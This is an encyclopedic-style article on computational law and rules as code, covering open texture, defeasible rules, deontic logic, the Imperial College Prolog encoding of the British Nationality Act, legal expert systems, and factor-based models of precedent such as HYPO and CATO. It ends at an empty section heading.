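# Computational law, rules as code and formalized legal reasoning

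## What it means to write a law as code

Computational law is the field that represents legal rules in formal languages so that software can apply, check or analyse them. Lawyers and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, applying it to nationality statutes, tax codes, welfare benefits, loan agreements and traffic rules, among others. A formalization, or encoding, is a version of a legal rule in a language with a fixed grammar and fixed meanings, such as a logical notation or a programming language. Governments have recently taken up part of the field under the name "rules as code", which usually means publishing or maintaining a machine-executable version of a law, regulation or policy. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, found no settled consensus on what rules as code is, perhaps because the people interested in it come from so many professions.

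A rule that might hang at the gate of a castle shows the basic operation: "A person over 65 may enter free, unless the site is closed." As an "if" rule it becomes:

```
x may enter free on date d
    if x is over 65 on date d
    and not [the site is closed on date d]
```

Here x stands for any person and d for any date. A set of rules in this form, a conclusion followed by its conditions, is a logic program, and a computer applies it by searching for a proof of whatever question the user asks. The same rule in Python, an ordinary programming language, looks like this:

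```python
from datetime import date

def age(born, day):
    had_birthday = (day.month, day.day) >= (born.month, born.day)
    return day.year - born.year - (0 if had_birthday else 1)

def may_enter_free(born, day, site_closed):
    return age(born, day) > 65 and not site_closed

print(may_enter_free(date(1961, 3, 1), date(2026, 10, 7), False))
```

The program prints "False". The visitor in the last line is 65 years and seven months old, and many people would call that "over 65", but the code counts completed years, and 65 is not greater than 65. The English sentence allows either reading, and the programmer chose one, perhaps without noticing. The code also returns "False" for a visitor aged 40, although the sentence at the gate doesn't cover 40-year-olds, who might enter free under some other rule. Someone also has to supply the fact that the site is open, because the Python version will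 not run without it. A logic program would normally treat the site as open if it could not prove it closed, a convention called negation as failure.

A careful drafter can fix all of this by writing "aged 66 or over" and naming the person who declares the site closed. Three features of law are harder to handle: terms that no definition can settle in advance for every case, rules with exceptions, and duties that people can break.

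### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 symposium paper on verifiability. He was arguing against a doctrine of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers to which he had belonged, that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. Waismann replied that nobody could conclusively verify even "There is a cat next door". You might see the animal, touch it and hear it purr, but if it later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, it would be unclear whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the predicate applies.

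Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people's use of it already fluctuates, and a more exact rule can remedy that. "Gold" may have no doubtful cases at present, yet a substance could turn up tomorrow that passes every chemical test for gold and emits an unknown radiation. Thornton (2023) explains in *Closing In on Open Texture* that Waismann allowed mathematical concepts a "closed" texture, since a triangle, unlike a cat, can be described completely. In the castle's rule, comparing two numbers is closed in this sense once someone has fixed how to count years, but "site" and "closed" are ordinary English words and remain open.

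In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart held that every general word in a rule has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of cases where people can reasonably dispute whether the word applies. Deduction alone cannot settle those cases. We can deduce that the rule forbids airplanes if they are vehicles, but someone must first decide whether they are. Hart thought that a sound decision in such cases rests on some view of what the law ought to be.

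He also described a shortcut that would tempt a programmer, which is to pick three features of a standard car (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treat them as the necessary and sufficient conditions for being a vehicle. The ban then covers an electric toy car but not bicycles, whatever the consequences for the park. Hart was criticising judges, but an encoding that fixes a definition of "vehicle" does the same thing. When he adopted Waismann's term in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he objected that such definitions settle future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Rule-makers cannot know every combination of facts that will arise, and their aims are unsettled for cases they have not imagined. Until a child arrives with an electric car, nobody has chosen between a quiet park and the child's pleasure.

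Hart nevertheless rejected scepticism about rules. In the same chapter he insisted that the life of the law consists to a very large extent of determinate rules that people apply without asking an official. Some rules exist mainly to settle a question clearly, such as which side of the road to drive on or what formalities a transfer of land requires. Encodings would probably do best with rules of this kind.

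The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's words settle even the core cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked whether the park rule would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's claim that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Fuller is right, a programmer who encodes only the words leaves out the rule's purpose, which is needed every time the rule is applied. But a gatekeeper could turn away cars for years without meeting such a truck, so Fuller's example is better evidence that the words can give the wrong result in a plain case than that they usually do.

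Scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Bix (1991) argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that they did not. Waismann had in mind events no one could have imagined, whereas Hart's legislators were thinking of motor cars and could easily have thought of skateboards. On Bix's reading, Hart was mainly making a policy argument that judges should apply rules in a way that leaves them some discretion, and the nature of language does not prove his case. Thornton also argues that there are two separate phenomena, and blames the English translation for the confusion. Waismann's German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means "porosity of concepts". "Open texture" leaves out the word "concepts", which made it easy to speak of the open texture of law itself.

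The difference matters to anyone encoding a law. Bix imagines a drafter who spends hours listing every object in a park that might count as a vehicle. The list removes most of Hart's doubtful cases but introduces the rigidity he warned about, and the remaining doubts begin to look like Waismann's. Longer definitions therefore reduce open texture in practice but never eliminate it.

### Exceptions

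A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Suppose the castle's staff know only that Maria is 70 and conclude that she may enter free. If they then learn that the site is closed today, they withdraw the conclusion, although Maria is still 70 and the rule still stands.

Classical logic does not allow a conclusion to be withdrawn in this way. If "over 65" implies "may enter free", and Maria is over 65, the conclusion follows whatever other premises anyone adds. A logician can move the exception into the condition, so that "over 65 and site not closed" implies "may enter free". But then nothing follows about Maria until someone proves that the site is not closed, and a rule with twenty exceptions would need twenty such proofs before it gave any conclusion. With a defeasible rule, the conclusion stands until someone shows that an exception applies.

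Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, credits an early paper by Hart with perhaps the first clear statement of the idea and with introducing the term. Hart's later example was a promise to visit a friend. If keeping it would mean neglecting someone dangerously ill, most people accept that as a reason to break it, but still believe that promises bind. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule", he wrote. Hart was speaking of exceptions that nobody can list in full, which makes such a rule difficult to program. The castle's sign names its only exception, so one line of code can handle it.

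Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, disputes the view, which he attributes to Hart and his followers, that legal rules are necessarily defeasible, meaning open to exceptions outside their text. He thinks only some rules in some legal systems are defeasible. If he is right, a programmer has to ask, for each rule, whether the courts or officials who apply it accept such exceptions.

### Duties that people break

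Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) observe in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that substantial amounts of statutory law are basically definitional. A provision that defines who is a citizen, for example, imposes no duty that anyone could violate. Other rules command or forbid, and encoding them requires a way to express "ought".

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, supplies one. Its modern form goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's paper *Deontic Logic* (1951). The logic has three operators. Let p be "the visitor leaves by six".

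- Op: the visitor ought to leave by six.
- Pp: the visitor may leave by six. This is the same as not-O-not-p: the visitor has no obligation to do otherwise.
- Fp: the visitor must not leave by six. This is the same as O-not-p.

Any one of the operators is enough to define the others. Von Wright himself started from permission, and later textbooks usually start from obligation.

He modelled the operators on those for necessity and possibility, but the analogy fails in one respect. Whatever is necessarily true is true, but p does not follow from Op, because what ought to be so may not be. Suppose a programmer ignores this and encodes the closing rule as a plain fact about visitors, "if x is a visitor, x leaves by six". At seven Tom is still in the rose garden. The encoding implies that he has left, the guard's report shows that he has not, and in classical logic any statement follows from a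 contradiction. With the operator there is no contradiction, because Op and not-p can both be true, and a breach is the case in which they are.

The usual systems replace the principle that fails with a weaker one, that if p is obligatory, p is also permitted. Under this principle, nobody can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, though actual legal systems sometimes impose such conflicting duties. The simple logic also produces paradoxes when one duty arises from the breach of another, such as a duty to pay interest on a late payment.

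Even a simple phrase like "may enter free" needs more than one rule. Pp, with p as "Maria enters without paying", records only that Maria has no duty to pay. Her right is of little use to her unless the cashier also has a duty not to charge her, which an encoding must express as a separate O-rule addressed to the cashier.

### Allen, LEGOL and TAXMAN

The first proposals were about drafting and interpreting legal documents and had little to do with automatic decisions. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen published *Symbolic Logic* in the *Yale Law Journal*, arguing that lawyers should use logical notation for both tasks. He wanted to address the ambiguity that comes from sentence structure. "A resident or student over 65 may enter free" could admit every resident, or only residents over 65, and the definitions of the words don't settle which. A drafter who has to write the rule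 with explicit connectives and brackets must choose. Sergot and colleagues credit Allen with two further points that they rediscovered in practice: drafters can derive consequences from a logical version of a rule and so test it before it comes into force, and most of these benefits do not depend on using a computer.

In the 1970s, Ronald Stamper, who studied information systems at the London School of Economics, wanted a formal language for specifying the rules that organisations run on. Legislation gave him a large public stock of rules to practise on, and the result was LEGOL, short for "legally oriented language". It held facts in tables, much as a relational database does, and recorded when each fact began and ended, because entitlements such as sick pay depend on what was true at a particular time.

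TAXMAN, which the American scholar L. Thorne McCarty described in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977, was an experiment in artificial intelligence. The user described a corporate transaction to the program, including who owned which shares and who transferred what to whom. The program worked out whether the transaction met the statutory definition of a reorganization, which can escape immediate tax in the United States. The method suited these definitions, which are intricate but mostly concrete, but not the requirements that judges had added, such as the rule that a reorganization must serve a genuine business purpose. McCarty went on to study how lawyers stretch such concepts from one case to the next.

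### Four aims

Allen wanted better drafts, Stamper wanted a specification language, and McCarty wanted a model of legal analysis. People still mean different things by turning law into code, and at least four aims are worth distinguishing. The castle's rule shows how little these aims have in common.

| Aim | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing law as data | The text of the rule | The same text with machine-readable labels: its number, the date it took effect, a link to the definition of "site" |
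| Calculating results | A birth date, a visiting date, whether the site is closed | "Free", or a price |
| Checking conduct | The day's ticket records | A list of visitors over 65 whom the cashier charged |
| Arguing about meaning | A dispute: the keep was shut and the gardens were open | Reasons for and against calling the site "closed" |

An encoding built for one of these can be useless for another. The labels can't be used to calculate anything. The Python function above calculates well enough, but it takes "closed" as a yes-or-no input, so it can't help two people who disagree about whether the castle was closed. Checking conduct usually requires the deontic operators, which a price calculator doesn't need. Sergot and colleagues said that their program applied rules mechanically to individual cases, and that they had not addressed what they called the much more difficult problem of simulating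 legal reasoning.

The aims also differ in how serious a mistake would be. Diver places rules-as-code projects on a spectrum by how much they could change law itself. Near one end, labels help people search and archive legal texts. Further along, public bodies use encodings to deliver services, and one danger is that people will treat a benefits calculator's answer as legally accurate when it is not. At the far end, a legislature would enact the code as the law and have it enforced automatically. If the programmer of such a law counted completed years, as in the castle's function, the age of free entry would change.

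## The British Nationality Act as a logic program

The British Nationality Act 1981 introduced several new classes of British citizenship and came into force on 1 January 1983. That summer, Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London translated most of it into rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They chose this Act partly because it was controversial, and they hoped a formal version might clarify the issues in dispute. The Act was also fairly self-contained, and no case law had yet complicated it.

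Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The other pages dealt mostly with amendments to other statutes, offences, and decisions at the discretion of the Secretary of State, the responsible minister. The translation came to about 500 rules, far too many for the small computers that ran the group's version of Prolog, and the group spent most of the autumn trying to save memory. By December about 150 rules, those on acquiring British citizenship, ran on a machine with 128 kilobytes. The group had still not moved the remaining rules to a larger computer when it published its paper in 1986.

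### Building the rule

Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement (the day the Act came into force) a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is either (a) a British citizen or (b) settled in the United Kingdom. A first attempt at paragraph (a) looks like this:

```
x is a British citizen
    if x was born in the UK on date d
    and d is on or after commencement
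    and p is a parent of x
    and p was a British citizen on d
```

The second condition reads "on or after" because the Act elsewhere defines "after commencement" to include the day itself. Paragraph (b) differs only in the last line. Instead of writing the whole rule twice, the authors gave the two alternatives a name:

```
x has a qualifying parent on date d
    if p is a parent of x
    and p was a British citizen on d

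x has a qualifying parent on date d
    if p is a parent of x
    and p was settled in the UK on d
```

The last two lines of the first rule then shrink to "and x has a qualifying parent on d". The program also needs facts that no drafter would write down, for example that mothers and fathers are parents and how many days each month has.

This version lasted until the authors reached section 1(3). That subsection lets some children register as citizens later, but only if they are not already citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". The program therefore had to record which section made someone a citizen, and when. The authors split the rule in two, one for acquiring citizenship and one for still having it:

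```
x acquires British citizenship on date d by section 1(1)
    if x was born in the UK on d
    and d is on or after commencement
    and x has a qualifying parent on d

x is a British citizen on date t by section s
    if x acquired British citizenship on date d by section s
    and t is on or after d
    and x is alive on t
    and not [x ceased to be a citizen between d and t]
```

Section 1(1) doesn't state the moment at which a person becomes a citizen. The authors assumed that it was birth.

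The word "parent" caused more trouble. Under section 50(9), a man is the father only of his legitimate children, while a woman is the mother of all of hers, a distinction that needed only a small adjustment. But section 47 allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry later, so a man can become a child's father, for the purposes of the Act, years after the birth. "p is a parent of x" had to become "p is a parent of x on date d" in every rule that used it. Section 48, on children born after a parent's death, required only some extra rules. The paper admits that whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck, depending on how convenient the original terms turned out to be, and it presents trial and error as unavoidable. Nobody can rigorously prove that a set of rules matches an English statute, whereas a programmer can check a program against its specification. Researchers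 who now ask language models to write such rules face the same difficulty.

### Peter, born 3 May 1983

The paper records a consultation in which the user asked whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog works backwards from a conclusion to its conditions, trying the rules in the order the programmer wrote them. When it reached a condition that no rule or stored fact could settle, an add-on called APES turned it into a question for the user.

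The user's first answers established that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983 and was still alive. The program then prompted for his father's name. When the user typed "why", it displayed the rules behind the question: a father is a parent, and a parent who was a citizen on 3 May 1983 would make Peter a citizen under section 1(1). The user named William, and the program began checking whether William was a citizen.

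William was born in the United Kingdom on 1 March 1952, too early to qualify under section 1(1). The program then tried other routes, and the user answered that he had been neither found abandoned as a newborn nor adopted. Section 11(1), which made certain existing citizens British citizens when the Act came into force, succeeded. It required William to have been a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies on 31 December 1982, with the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The user confirmed both conditions and that Peter had neither renounced nor lost his citizenship. The program concluded that Peter was a British citizen by section 1(1), and typing "how" displayed the derivation step by step.

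One of these questions was pointless, because the section on abandoned infants covers only those found after the Act took effect, when William was already 30. The paper acknowledges that little effort went into ordering the questions. More importantly, the right of abode is itself a legal conclusion under another statute, the Immigration Act 1971, but the program accepted the user's word for it. The paper suggests that an expert or an encoding of the 1971 Act could supply the answer, and a later project at Imperial did encode part of that Act. The paper describes the testing as limited, mostly to trying out real and imaginary people, and a fully working system was never the aim.

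### The abandoned infant

The last condition in the rule for having citizenship contains a "not". "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" usually treats "not" as negation as failure, under which "not Q" holds when every attempt to prove Q fails. The justification is the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. Negation as failure suits exceptions well. For example, section 11(2) excludes some people from section 11(1), and it is natural to treat William as outside the exclusion if nobody can show that he falls within it.

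The assumption is unsafe if the encoding omits a way to become a citizen. Robert Kowalski, who led the logic programming work at Imperial, pointed out in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) that negation as failure treats every list of conditions as complete, whether or not the drafters meant it to be. He found that section 37(4) of the Act makes one such list complete by providing that nobody shall have the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act. He proposed that programmers declare which lists are complete and use negation as failure only for those.

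Section 1(2) causes a different problem. It concerns a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom after commencement. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats the child as born in the country after commencement to a qualifying parent. The authors' rule was roughly this:

```
x acquires British citizenship on date d by section 1(2)
    if x was found abandoned in the UK as a newborn on d
    and d is on or after commencement
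    and not [x was not born in the UK on or after commencement]
    and not [x was not born to a qualifying parent]
```

Suppose that nobody knows who the parents are, and that both "nots" in the last line mean failure to prove. The program cannot prove that the child has a qualifying parent, so it accepts "x was not born to a qualifying parent". This makes the last condition false, and the child does not get citizenship. The Act intends the child to be a citizen unless there is evidence that neither parent qualifies, so the encoding has reversed the burden of proof.

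| What is known about the parents | Result if both "nots" mean failure to prove | Result under section 1(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Mother identified and not qualified, father unknown | Not a citizen | Citizen |
| Mother identified as a British citizen | Citizen | Citizen |
| Both identified, neither qualified | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |

Reading both "nots" as classical negation does not help either, because they cancel out and someone again has to prove that a parent qualifies. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" concluded that the outer "not" should mean failure to prove and the inner one ordinary falsehood, but the version of Prolog used had no ordinary negation. The program instead replaced the inner negative with a positive statement. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK", and "not born to a qualifying parent" became a rule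 that both parents are known and neither qualified at the time of the birth. If either parent is unknown, the program can't prove that statement, so the child is a citizen.

To apply the new rule, the program also had to establish that an identified parent was not a citizen, which meant ruling out every route to citizenship in the Act. That was too much to write out, so the authors had the program ask the user instead. They called this not entirely satisfactory but reasonable for most practical purposes.

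Formalizing the Act also revealed a gap in it. If the police trace the parents when the child is six, and neither was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth, then the contrary has been shown and the conclusion that the child is a citizen must be withdrawn. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this and thought the drafters had not foreseen it. Their own rules allow citizenship to end by renunciation, deprivation or death, none of which covers this case.

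### Counterfactuals, discretion and good character

The Act also contains counterfactual conditions. One provision depends on whether a person acquired citizenship through a parent at commencement, and it also counts anyone who "would have done so but for his having died". It is generally hard to determine what would have been true of a dead person had he lived. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" interprets the phrase more narrowly, as the drafters' way to avoid writing out a long list of conditions. The paper writes out that list, with one set of rules for people alive at commencement and another for people who had died earlier but had met all the other conditions. This was tedious, added many rules, and depended on guessing the drafters' intention correctly.

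Ministerial discretion was easier to formalize than it looked. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years "in the special circumstances of a particular case". The program has one rule for the normal limit and another for six years, which adds the condition that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. These rules are enough to work out who is a citizen once that decision has been made, but they would not help an official decide whether the circumstances were special.

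Prohibitions addressed to the minister are harder to write as rules. Section 40(5) forbids the Secretary of State to deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. Kowalski showed that if a programmer writes this as an ordinary rule, "the minister is satisfied if the minister has deprived x of citizenship", the program infers from any deprivation, however arbitrary, that the minister was properly satisfied. He proposed treating such provisions as constraints, statements that must stay consistent with the rest of the program, and showed that a programmer can often remove them by adding a condition to the rules that permit the act. Section 44(2), which frees the minister from giving reasons for discretionary decisions, can't be removed in this way.

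The Act leaves vague terms such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. The program uses the simplest method available, which is to assume that such a term applies and add it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The condition shows the reader what the rules leave open. This works because vague terms occur only at the lowest level of detail in this Act, below concrete matters such as dates and places of birth.

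Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, argued that asking the user to settle an open-textured term is satisfactory only when the user is a legal expert, and that this makes the system less useful. In its 2022 assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, the computational law research project COHUBICOL similarly objected that only courts and tribunals can settle such a term's meaning with authority, and that a user's reading may differ from theirs.

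### An unusually suitable Act

Trevor Bench-Capon, who worked on the group's next large project, concluded that the program performed so well as an adviser because of special features of the Act. Routen and Bench-Capon repeated the point in *Hierarchical formalizations* (1991) and warned that in general the method gives only a first approximation to a practical system. The group's reasons for choosing the Act also suggest this, since few statutes are so new that no judge has ruled on them, or reduce so neatly to questions about where and when people were born.

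The comparison came from work on supplementary benefit, then the main means-tested benefit in Britain. Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues report in *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law* that a team at Imperial began to put a large part of the legislation on it into logic in April 1986. The work was part of a five-year collaboration with industry and government, centred on the Department of Health and Social Security. One strand of it, described in Bench-Capon's *Support for Policy Makers* (1987), was meant to help officials formulate new legislation.

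Welfare law contained far more exceptions and special cases than the British Nationality Act. A program that built every exception into its general rule would have had to ask ordinary claimants whether they were refugees or share fishermen, because those groups receive special treatment. Another provision treated a person as blind if he had regained his sight within the previous six months. If a programmer adds the rule "x is blind if x recently regained sight", the program can conclude that a person both can and cannot see. If the programmer instead adds a second concept of blindness, every rule that mentions blindness may need changing, and the code no longer resembles the law.

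Routen and Bench-Capon argued from such cases that an encoding should keep the structure of the text. Sergot and colleagues had already valued this resemblance because it makes errors easier to find and amendments easier to make. A pension rule shows the problems that arise without it. One British pension went to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and another part of the Act defined that age as 65 for men and 60 for women. In August 1978, an expert might have said that the pension was for "men over 95 and women over 90". A program built on that answer would have been wrong within a year, because eligibility depends on date of birth, not current age. A program with the correct birth dates would still be hard to update if Parliament changed the definition of pensionable age, because nothing in the code would connect the dates to that definition.

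A logic program is harder to build if it keeps the structure of the statute. Section 79 of the Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy in one subsection, and the next subsection lists where the exceptions are. An encoding that copies this arrangement needs statements about other rules, such as "79(1) is subject to Schedule 1", as well as statements about tenants and houses. Plain Prolog cannot directly apply statements about rules, so Routen and Bench-Capon sketched a second program to interpret them and warned that a full version would be very difficult to build. Catala, a more recent language for tax and benefits law, has exceptions built in.

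### Leith and Kowalski

Philip Leith began a doctorate on legal expert systems in a computer science department around 1981 and soon turned against the idea. His examiners told him to deal more fully with logic programming, which he had dismissed in a page or two, and he published the extra work as *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986). The journal that printed the article distanced itself from it. The dispute reached *The Guardian* in March 1987, and Kowalski replied there in April. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), Leith conceded that his tone could perhaps have been more measured, and restated his arguments.

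Leith objects that the "if" in the citizenship rule is a contested logical connective, and that the Imperial group never explained why its reading was the right one. The objection is partly fair, and Kowalski concedes a version of it in his later paper on unintended "only ifs". But Leith also wrongly calls these ordinary conditional rules counterfactuals, and the 1986 paper had singled out the Act's real counterfactuals as a problem.

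Leith's argument about law is stronger. He says a legal position develops through confrontation with an opposing one. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who told them that knowledge of procedure, a feel for the facts and the identity of the judge often mattered more than rules. Leith found it ludicrous to imagine two litigants waving rival printouts at a judge. Barristers, however, mostly see contested cases, while an official who processes passport applications sees many cases like Peter's, in which nobody disputes the person's citizenship.

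The Imperial group had never claimed to simulate legal reasoning, and Routen and Bench-Capon reply that, to their knowledge, nobody in the field held that legal reasoning was only deduction. They also explain how lawyers can disagree although a given encoding yields a single answer. The lawyers may prefer different encodings, one reading a statutory "if" as "only if". They may agree on the rule but dispute whether a house is "hard to heat". Or one may appeal to a principle outside the statute, as a New York court did when it refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim. In the second and third cases, the program does not address the point in dispute. Bench-Capon (1994) still defended an executable version of the legislation as the core of a legal system, provided that its builders added case law and interpretative material.

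In a review of Richard Susskind's book *Expert Systems in Law* (1987), Ennals judged that Leith had misunderstood the project but was right that the programmers lacked legal knowledge. Ennals had worked under Kowalski, so his agreement with Leith probably deserves more weight than his criticism.

### The rise and decline of legal expert systems

The nationality program became a model for legal expert systems, programs that answer legal questions by applying hand-written rules to facts the user supplies. Builders of medical expert systems had to get the rules from specialists, who often could not put what they knew into words. In law, much of that work seemed already done, because Parliament had published the rules. Public money was also available through the Alvey Programme, a government scheme to rescue the British computer industry that spent about £200 million on computing research. Leith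 recalls that logic programming was the scheme's favoured method for legal applications.

The best-known product was the Latent Damage System, which the lawyer Phillip Capper and Susskind published in 1988. Latent damage is harm that nobody could have noticed when it happened, such as a defect in a building's foundations. Under English law, a victim of negligence can sue within six years of the damage, or within three years of when he could have known of it, but no later than fifteen years after the negligent act. The system took the user through the questions needed to find the deadline. Leith notes that it covered six pages of dense legislation. According to Ennals, Susskind concluded that legal philosophy raised no obstacle to rule-based systems of limited scope.

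Few other systems got that far. One designed to guide sentencing in magistrates' courts never got past a demonstration, and Leith doubts that magistrates had wanted it. MYCIN, the medical program that had inspired much of the field, was not used on hospital wards. Fear of liability discouraged firms from selling legal advice programs to the public. By 2000 most researchers had replaced the term "legal expert system" with the more modest "decision support system".

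Leith treats this as the collapse of the idea and quotes Kowalski's 2001 admission that logic programming had "failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises". Kowalski was conceding that it had not replaced languages such as Java, which is a separate question from whether it suits statutes. He has since written that logic programming has arguably been the dominant way of representing legal documents in AI and law research. Leith's evidence that hardly anyone used the systems is harder to answer.

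Some commercial descendants found users, mostly where an organisation must apply detailed rules to large numbers of people. SoftLaw, an Australian company, built rule-based software that the country's Department of Veterans' Affairs used in the 1990s to assess compensation claims. Oracle later acquired the technology and sold it as Oracle Policy Automation, then as Oracle Intelligent Advisor. Tax-preparation programs such as TurboTax work in a similar way, asking taxpayers a series of questions and computing the return from the answers.

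## Modelling precedent and argument in the wild-animal cases

The nationality program left its user to interpret terms such as "good character", but judges have to interpret such terms themselves. When no rule settles a question, or two rules conflict, they argue from earlier decisions. Researchers have tried to model this reasoning since the 1980s, and many have tested their models on the same few disputes about who owns a wild animal that someone was chasing. The lawyer Donald Berman and the computer scientist Carole Hafner introduced these cases to the field in 1993. Gordon and Walton, in *Pierson vs. Post Revisited*, call the best known of them an important benchmark for computational models of argument. Researchers later added a dispute about a baseball to the set.

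- *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (England, 1707). Keeble lured wild ducks to his pond with decoys and shot them for sale. Hickeringill, out of malice, fired guns to scare them away. Keeble won.
- *Pierson v. Post* (New York, 1805). Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land. Pierson intercepted the fox, killed it and carried it off. Pierson won.
- *Young v. Hitchens* (England, 1844). Young, a commercial fisherman, had spread a net of 140 fathoms (about 256 metres) and nearly closed it around some fish. Hitchens went in through the gap, spread his own net and caught them. Hitchens won.
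- *Popov v. Hayashi* (California, 2002). The ball from Barry Bonds's record 73rd home run of the season landed in Popov's glove, a crowd knocked him down, and Hayashi, who had not taken part in the attack, picked it up. Nobody could establish whether Popov would have held on to it. The judge ordered the two men to sell the ball and split the money equally.

A single line of Prolog can express the rule "a wild animal belongs to whoever first takes possession of it", but it would not decide any of these cases, because "possession" is open-textured and the parties were arguing about what it covers.

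### Citing and distinguishing

The main technique for such arguments came from American trade secrets law. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland in the 1980s, described each case by "dimensions", scales along which the facts can favour one side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders who had learned the secret. CATO, which Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from cases, replaced these with 26 factors, typical patterns of facts that each favour one side and are either present or absent. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists them all. For example, F6 is that the plaintiff adopted security measures, and F16, which favours the defendant, is that others could learn the information by reverse engineering.

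*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987) was one of CATO's cases. Mason served a popular cocktail at his restaurant in Alabama and kept the recipe from his customers. He told part of it to a sales representative of the distillery, which later promoted the drink nationally without paying him. The court accepted that a recipe could be a trade secret even though competitors might easily duplicate it. Suppose that a sauce maker now sues a rival and cites *Mason*:

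| Factor | Favours | *Mason* | Sauce maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | No |
| F6 Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| F10 Plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | No | Yes |
| F15 Plaintiff was the only maker of the product | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| F16 Others could reverse-engineer it | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
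| F21 Defendant knew that it was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | No |

The sauce maker can cite *Mason* because the plaintiff won there and both plaintiffs took security measures. The rival can distinguish it by pointing to strengths that Mason had and the sauce maker lacks (F15 and F21), or to a weakness that only the sauce maker has (F10). F1 doesn't help the rival, because its absence strengthens the sauce maker's position. The rival can also look for a counterexample, a case that the defendant won despite the same shared factors. HYPO produced such arguments as a citation, followed by a response and then a rebuttal.

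CATO added a hierarchy in which factors support more general concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was secret. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines the arguments this allows. The sauce maker can downplay the absence of F21 if another factor on its side effectively supports the same concern, such as a non-disclosure agreement that the rival signed (F4). If no such factor exists, the rival can emphasise the difference.

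### The purposes behind the factors

Berman and Hafner thought that something was missing from this method, and used the animal cases to show what. Four factors describe the first three:

| Case | For the pursuer | For the other party | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeble* | Earning his living; on his own land | Pursuer lacked possession | Pursuer |
| *Pierson* | None | Pursuer lacked possession | Other party |
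| *Young* | Earning his living | Pursuer lacked possession; other party also earning his living | Other party |

Counting shared factors does not explain why it matters that Keeble sold his ducks. Berman and Hafner argued that a model also needs to include the purposes a decision would serve. Schafer (2017) made a related complaint in *Formal models of statutory interpretation in multilingual legal systems* about systems that settle vague terms from past cases. According to Schafer, such a system may correctly conclude that a toy car is not a "vehicle" because no earlier case under the park rule involved a toy, but it normally leaves out the reasoning that led the judges to those earlier decisions.

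In 2003 Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor attached a value to each factor. Protecting people who earn a living promotes productivity, protecting landowners promotes security of property, and requiring possession reduces litigation, because possession is easier to prove than pursuit. They treated legal reasoning as constructing a theory that ranks values to explain past decisions. One such theory ranks productivity above reducing litigation. Keeble wins because he was earning a living. Post was hunting for sport, so nothing outweighs his lack of possession. In *Young* both men were fishing for a living, so productivity favours both sides and reducing litigation decides the case for Hitchens.

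A different ranking, with security of property first, reducing litigation second and productivity last, explains the same three results. But if a prankster rather than a competitor had disturbed Young's net, Young would win under the first ranking and lose under this one. The values therefore show what a court has to choose between, but three decisions are too few to determine which it would choose. Researchers have also disagreed about which considerations influenced the courts. Berman and Hafner attributed the result in *Young* to a preference for legal certainty, whereas Bench-Capon (2002), in *Representation of Case Law as an Argumentation Framework*, attributed it to the court's view that regulating competition was not its job.

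### When a precedent binds

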